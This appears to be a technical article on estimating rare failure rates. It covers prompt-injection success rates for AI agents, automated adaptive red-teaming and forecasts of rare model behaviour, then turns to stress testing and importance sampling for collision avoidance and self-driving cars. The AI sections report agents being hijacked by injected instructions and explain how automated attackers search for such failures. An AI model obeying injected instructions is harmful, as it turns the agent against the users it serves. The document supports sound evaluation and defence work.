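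Fable 5.1's figures also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter detects a possible cybersecurity request. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is far more robust than the combined rate of 56.87% implies, although the filter may have left it the easier cases. Customers get both models, so the combined rate is still the relevant one for them.

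Anthropic ran a similar test with 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. Out of 2,800 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed two, each in a different scenario, and Opus 5 failed five, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 looks better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, but both differences are small enough to be luck.

Earlier models did much worse at this kind of task. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the 200-attempt rate would have been almost 100%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. That result was probably partly due to a weak attacker,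 since the stronger Shade now easily breaks coding scenarios on newer models.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in 10 environments. If the environments had been equally vulnerable, 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 of them. With the product's full safeguards, no attack succeeded. Zero in 110 environments is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of such environments, and the attacks had not been revised to get past the safeguards.

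### How much does feedback add?

On a second attempt, an attacker can repeat the same text, try an unrelated one, or improve on the first. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts that improve on earlier ones, using a program from Microsoft Research. One language model, the Challenger, writes a test. The target system responds, and another model, the Judge, decides whether the target failed. The program stores the result and uses it to choose what to test next.

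To choose among 12 categories of risk, the program often uses a method called Thompson sampling. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2). A category with 3 failures in 10 tests averages 0.33, one with no failures in 10 averages 0.08, and an untested one averages 0.50. The program therefore returns to productive categories but also keeps trying those it knows little about. The Challenger sees recent results and must vary the setting, language or format, so that it doesn't keep rewriting one successful prompt.

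The researchers compared this search with sending unchanged stored prompts to seven models. The gap was largest for agents with simulated tools, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures and the adaptive search produced a substantial number on every model. The researchers ran 3,254 stored cases and 3,200 adaptive tests on these agents, so extra attempts can't explain the gap.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the baseline also had no Challenger to rewrite the stored prompts. A capable model might have found many of the same failures by rewriting each prompt once, without seeing any results. The baseline also didn't repeat each prompt, which would have caught intermittent failures. To measure what feedback adds, the same Challenger would have to write the same number of tests with and without access to earlier results.

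Another experiment in the CART paper suggests that the Challenger's skill matters a great deal. Seven models each served as Challenger and as Judge, always with Kimi K2.6 as the target. Averaged over the Judges, GPT-5.5 found failures in 57.8% of its tests, while the other six Challengers ranged from 12.7% to 25.8%, although all seven used the same feedback loop. Differences between Challengers accounted for 73.9% of the variation in the results, and differences between Judges accounted for 5.6%.

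The choice of Judge could still matter in particular cases. GPT-5.5's failure rate was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as Judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of that gap may be due to stricter grading, and part may be because each Judge's verdicts steered the search differently.

The adaptive search also tested for more kinds of failure, including invented facts and needless refusals, while many of the stored prompts were plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues had average risk scores from both methods for all seven models on three abilities, including following instructions correctly. The adaptive search gave the higher score in 13 of these 21 comparisons and the lower in 8. This advantage is much less consistent than the overall failure rates suggest, although the tests within each ability were not matched for difficulty.

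### Forecasting from small tests

A developer can try a few thousand queries before release, but a popular model may receive billions afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) introduced a way to extrapolate from the test queries to the much larger number in deployment. The method estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that query with the unwanted behaviour. An estimate as low as 0.1% can reveal a risk before the behaviour has ever occurred.

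The forecast uses only the highest of these probabilities. The researchers convert each one to

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given ψ falls along a straight line. After fitting the line to the highest values, they extend it to the point where only one query in n should lie above it. This gives the highest probability to expect among n queries.

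Under this assumption, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1%, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two-thirds of its value. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 13% for 100,000 and 26% for a million.

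The researchers tested such forecasts on up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used to fit the line. In their tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but too rough to set a precise safety limit, since with a forecast of 2% the true value could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

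The method also requires the test queries to resemble the later ones, and the tail to continue smoothly. System B violates the second condition. A sample of 100 of its tasks would include no vulnerable ones 37% of the time. The sampled tasks would then never fail, so they would provide no basis for a forecast.

Attackers violate the first condition because they change their queries in response to the model. The researchers acknowledge this and studied only an increase in the number of queries, not a change in the kind of query. A forecast for ordinary use therefore does not cover a persistent attacker. They suggest that developers track the highest elicitation probability after release so they can update the forecast as users' behaviour changes. Developers could also search directly for the rare behaviour, but the result would then depend on whether they search in the right places.

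### When published rates can be compared

The safest comparisons come from a single test that gives the same attacker the same number of attempts against every model. OpenAI's figures of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra come close to this, as do the rows in the Shade table. Even in these comparisons, readers need to check whether a percentage refers to attempts or scenarios. Fable 5.1's result against the stronger Shade is 57% of attempts but 95% of scenarios.

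Results under the same benchmark name may come from different versions. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%. In between, the test set used for the reported results had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so the increase doesn't mean that the model became less safe. The benchmark will keep changing because Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

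The choice of models in those competitions also affects the scores. Participants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so these models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models nobody attacked. The same problem arises when testers keep questions because one model failed them. Anthropic now leaves out the models that participants targeted. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but a model closely related to a targeted one may still share its weaknesses.

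Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had let the model reason first. Anthropic corrected this in the September card, so its new figures for those settings aren't comparable with the old ones.

Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is reasonable but approximate. Both figures come from Gray Swan, allow 15 attempts and use attacks from the same competitions, but the two sets of attacks are not identical. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its general filters but without its defences against prompt injection, and tested Astra with safeguards switched on. This should have favoured Astra, which makes Fable 5.1's lead on these stored attacks more convincing. The comparison doesn't measure how the two would perform against an attacker trained on either of them. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

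Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest in which people attack agents as companies actually deploy them, with large prizes for successful injections. This should reveal weaknesses that tests of the model alone miss. Calculating a success rate from the results will be harder, because participants choose which agents to attack and when to give up.

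## Searching for crashes in simulated driving and flight

Testers can estimate a failure rate from a search for failures if they know how likely each situation would be in ordinary use. Aviation and road traffic come closest to meeting this condition, because radar tracks and traffic recordings show how pilots and drivers usually behave. Testers can build a simulator from these records, bias it towards crashes and then correct the results for that bias.

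### Steering aircraft towards a collision

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) tested a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. The paper searched for near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full.

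Each simulated encounter starts with aircraft on converging paths and advances one second at a time. At each step, a statistical model based on radar data randomly changes how the pilots turn, climb and accelerate. If ACAS X issues an instruction, the simulated pilot follows it after five seconds, or after three if the instruction replaces an earlier one. The search controls only the random changes.

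The search program receives a reward at each step:

- log p(x | s) while the flight continues, where x is the random change and p(x | s) is its probability density in the current situation s
- a fixed bonus if the flight ends in a near-collision
- −d if the flight ends safely, where d is the closest the aircraft came to each other

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely path to a near-collision earns the highest total. For example, three mild changes with densities of 0.1 each score −6.9, while two ordinary changes (0.5 each) and one extreme one (0.001) score −8.3. Without the log-probability term, the search could return failures that no system could prevent, such as an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. The distance penalty lets the search build on flights that come close to failure. The first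 version of the reward treated all safe flights alike, which made the search little better than random sampling.

ACAS X came as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search could not save a position and return to it. Instead, it picks the seed of the random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them from the start. It uses Monte Carlo tree search with the same selection rule as ProbeLLM, but with seeds in place of questions and the average reward in place of the failure rate:

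1. At each point already in the tree, the program follows the seed that this rule favours. It also adds a new random seed whenever a point with N visits has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, which is about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
2. When the program reaches a new point, it adds the point to the tree and finishes the flight with random seeds.
3. It uses the total reward to update the averages along the path, and keeps a record of the best flight so far.

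### What the search found in ACAS X

The researchers ran 2,000 simulated flights for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. A pilot told to climb could then be below the other aircraft and climb towards it. Other cases required very unusual flying, such as a pilot accelerating hard against the instruction before obeying it. The simulator probably made sudden manoeuvres too common, because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots get before any instruction.

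The three-aircraft search exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same climb rate and drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of starting situations from which the search found at least one path to a near-collision, not a collision rate. The search finds one likely path but does not add up the probabilities of all the others. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% of about six million ordinary simulated encounters, roughly a thousandth of the 18%.

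Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators with the same seeds to search for encounters in which one system failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X also did better in ordinary simulation, with 17% fewer near-collisions over 75 million encounters. But the 28 paths came from only 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the counts are a poor measure of how much safer ACAS X is.

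Other researchers have since used adaptive stress testing to test road vehicles. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the method found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random simulation had found none.

### From biased tests to a crash rate

Importance sampling is the weighting method that Uesato and colleagues used to estimate their driving agent's crash rate from a biased search. Let x stand for everything that happens in one test, and let I(x) be 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is its probability in the biased simulator, then

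crash rate = E_P[I(x)] = E_q[I(x) × P(x)/q(x)]

where E_P and E_q are averages over ordinary and biased tests. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the test. Testers run n biased tests, add up the weights of those that crash, and divide by n.

Suppose a car crashes in one scenario in a million. With random runs, the standard error relative to the crash rate p is

√((1 − p) / (np))

so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million runs. Now suppose a biased simulator makes the car crash in 1% of runs, and every crash has a weight of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is still one in a million, because 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, but about 10,000 runs are enough to collect the 100 crashes.

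### Training other drivers to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test self-driving cars. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so it would take hundreds of millions of miles or more of ordinary driving to show that a self-driving car is equally safe.

Every tenth of a second, the simulator picks one of 33 actions for each surrounding car: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Recorded driving determines how likely each action is in each situation.

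To make the traffic more dangerous, the program estimates at each moment which car poses the greatest threat and which of its manoeuvres would be most dangerous. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre. That car's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their usual proportions, and all other cars drive normally. The self-driving car's software stays the same while the network learns, as KataGo did when researchers trained adversaries against it.

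The weight of a test is the product of the probability ratios at each step. Suppose a driver would normally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 50%. If the driver cuts in, the ratio is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If not, it is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. A test in which the driver doesn't cut in at the first such chance but does at the second has a weight of 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004.

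A network rewarded simply for causing crashes could leave these weights very uneven, so Feng and colleagues trained theirs to make the final estimate precise. If W(x) is the weight of a test, the variance of a single weighted result is

E_q[I(x) W(x)²] − p²

The crash rate p doesn't depend on the network, so the network only has to minimise the first term. Its reward for each training test is

−I(x) × W(x) × W_b(x)

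where W_b(x) is the weight under a separate, fixed rule that generates the training tests and gives the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability. Averaged over those tests, the reward equals minus the first term of the variance. The network is therefore penalised most for crashes that are fairly likely in ordinary traffic but that it seldom produces.

The fixed rule is important because a network that generated its own training tests could reduce its penalties by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, the resulting simulator underestimated the crash rate.

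Crashes are so rare that most of the training data contain no information about how to cause them. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only critical states, the moments when another driver's action can change the chance of a crash, and linked each one directly to the next. In one experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for each crash. Keeping only critical states removed 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on the full data made no progress. The researchers proved that dropping states where no action matters leaves the average learning signal unchanged and reduces the noise. In practice, their measure of danger identifies such states only approximately.

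### A thousand to a hundred thousand times faster

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
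| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the 400-metre drive, the researchers checked the method against 234 million ordinary simulated tests, in which the car crashed 0.158 times per million tests. In the biased simulator, it crashed in 0.321% of tests, about 20,000 times as often. After reweighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed, both overall and for different kinds of crash. But the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed a bias of about 20% in the total, and a larger one for any single kind of crash.

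On the test tracks, a real Lincoln car drove itself using the open-source software Autoware. The tracks were empty, but the car received radio messages about virtual vehicles around it. The speed-up of more than a hundred thousand comes only from these two tests, for which the researchers had simplified the traffic model. They estimated that the more realistic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. A speed-up of one or two thousand is therefore a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

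### When the correction fails

The weights can correct only for crashes that the biased simulator produces. If q(x) is zero for some kind of crash that happens in ordinary traffic, no number of runs will reveal it, and the estimate will be too low.

A kind of crash that the simulator produces too rarely is almost as bad. Suppose the true crash rate is one in a million, and half of it comes from rear-end crashes and half from side impacts. The biased simulator causes a rear-end crash in 1% of runs, with a weight of 0.00005 each, but a side impact in only one run in a million, with a weight of 0.5. The estimate is still correct on average, but in 10,000 runs the tester has a 99% chance of seeing no side impact. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 10%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single side impact raises the estimate to about fifty times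 the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the cost of uneven weights. If a share r of the biased runs crash, the squared relative standard error is

(1 − r + χ²) / (nr)

where χ² measures how far the mix of crashes in the biased simulator differs from the natural mix. It is 0 when all crashes have the same weight. In the example with side impacts it is about 2,500, so a true standard error of 10% would take 25 million runs. For Feng and colleagues' 400-metre drive, the published figures imply a χ² of about 9, so uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long as it would otherwise have been.

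Testers usually have to estimate this spread from the same runs, and the crashes that contribute most to it are the least likely to appear in them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also notes that confidence in the estimate is hard to quantify with few simulations and proposes an estimator with guarantees for finite samples.

### Does simulated traffic crash as often as real traffic?

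Even a perfect correction recovers only the crash rate of the ordinary simulator, which may differ greatly from the rate on real roads. Many standard driver models keep such large gaps between cars that the cars never crash. In a pilot run for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a common car-following model with its default settings produced no collisions, even though the car in front braked on command. The short gaps found in real traffic appeared only when the simulated drivers ranged from timid to aggressive.

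Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, blamed the way such models treat extreme behaviour. They trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration, then looked at how far real accelerations strayed from the prediction. Many models assume a normal distribution, in which a deviation of more than five standard deviations occurs less than once in a million times. Chen and colleagues instead set the chance of exceeding σ standard deviations at

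(1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

with a positive constant a and a negative constant k fitted to the data. For self-driving cars from the company Waymo, the fitted values put about 3% of accelerations beyond five standard deviations.

The choice of distribution greatly affected the simulated crash rate. With the normal distribution, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, while the real rate of about 2 per million miles would give around 70. With the new distribution, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for self-driving cars. The researchers estimated the real rate for self-driving cars at 0.6 to 1.0. Neither simulated rate differed significantly from the real one.

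This agreement is weaker than it sounds because the reported test statistics imply that the rate for human drivers comes from only four or five simulated crashes, which is compatible with a rate of about 1 to 8 per million miles. The normal distribution was also at a disadvantage because it was too narrow. The fitted Waymo curve has a standard deviation of about 2.1, when it would be 1 if the network had predicted the spread correctly. A normal distribution widened to match would put 1.6% of accelerations beyond the five-standard-deviation mark. It would still make deviations twice that size far too rare, so the shape of the curve matters as well as its width.

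Different simulators can give very different results for similar software. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles in simulated traffic, about 2,000 times the human rate, even though the simulator gave it the exact location of everything. Feng and colleagues' highway track figures imply about one crash per two million miles. The two tests used different versions of Autoware, different roads and different traffic models, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither can be taken as Autoware's crash rate without evidence from real roads.

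Another check compares the mix of crash types in simulation with the mix in real crash data, though even a perfect match would not show how often crashes happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduced CrashSim, which generated 16 types of crash in proportions close to the real ones, while two earlier generators were far off. CrashSim had used the real proportions as an input, which explains some of the agreement.

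*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that report failure rates without showing that their test cases reflect how often situations occur in reality. Its example is the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, which combines failures in ordinary and critical situations without explaining how common each type of situation is on real roads. The ranking also counts many failures that were not the tested car's fault.

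*Sim2Val* (2025) combines a small number of real tests with many simulated ones. If results in the simulator and on the road are correlated, testers can use the simulated results to tell whether the real sample was unusually easy or hard, and adjust for it. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are random draws from the traffic of interest. Companies often collect dangerous or interesting scenarios instead, and the paper suggests that importance sampling might correct for this.

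### Why language models are harder

To calculate a weight, a tester needs P(x), the probability of the test in ordinary use. Testers can estimate it from radar data for aircraft and from traffic recordings for cars, but researchers have no agreed distribution of prompts for language models. Suppose a search finds a type of prompt that always makes a model fail. If one prompt in ten million is of this type in one product and one in ten thousand in another, the failures it causes are a thousand times more frequent in the second product.

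The problem is easier when the prompt is fixed, because the model then defines the probability of every possible answer. Yang and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a rare kind of answer to a single prompt. They adjust a copy of the model until such answers become common, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. In tests on two small models, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for one class of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

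Long answers make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. If the original model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the weight of a 100-token answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. The copy may also learn to produce the unwanted answer in one way and rarely produce it in other ways, just as the simulator rarely produced side impacts. Yang and colleagues limit how far the copy can drift from the original, but acknowledge that the observed weights can't prove that the samples cover every way the event can happen.

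Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to random inputs to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely output. The estimate applies to the input distribution the researchers chose, which may differ from what real users will send. The forecasts of rare behaviour in the previous section also depend on test queries resembling later ones.

A company could estimate P from its records of past conversations. Those records don't give the probability of a new prompt generated by a search, so the company would also need a statistical model of how its users write. The resulting failure rate would apply to one product over one period and, like the forecasts, would not cover deliberate attackers.
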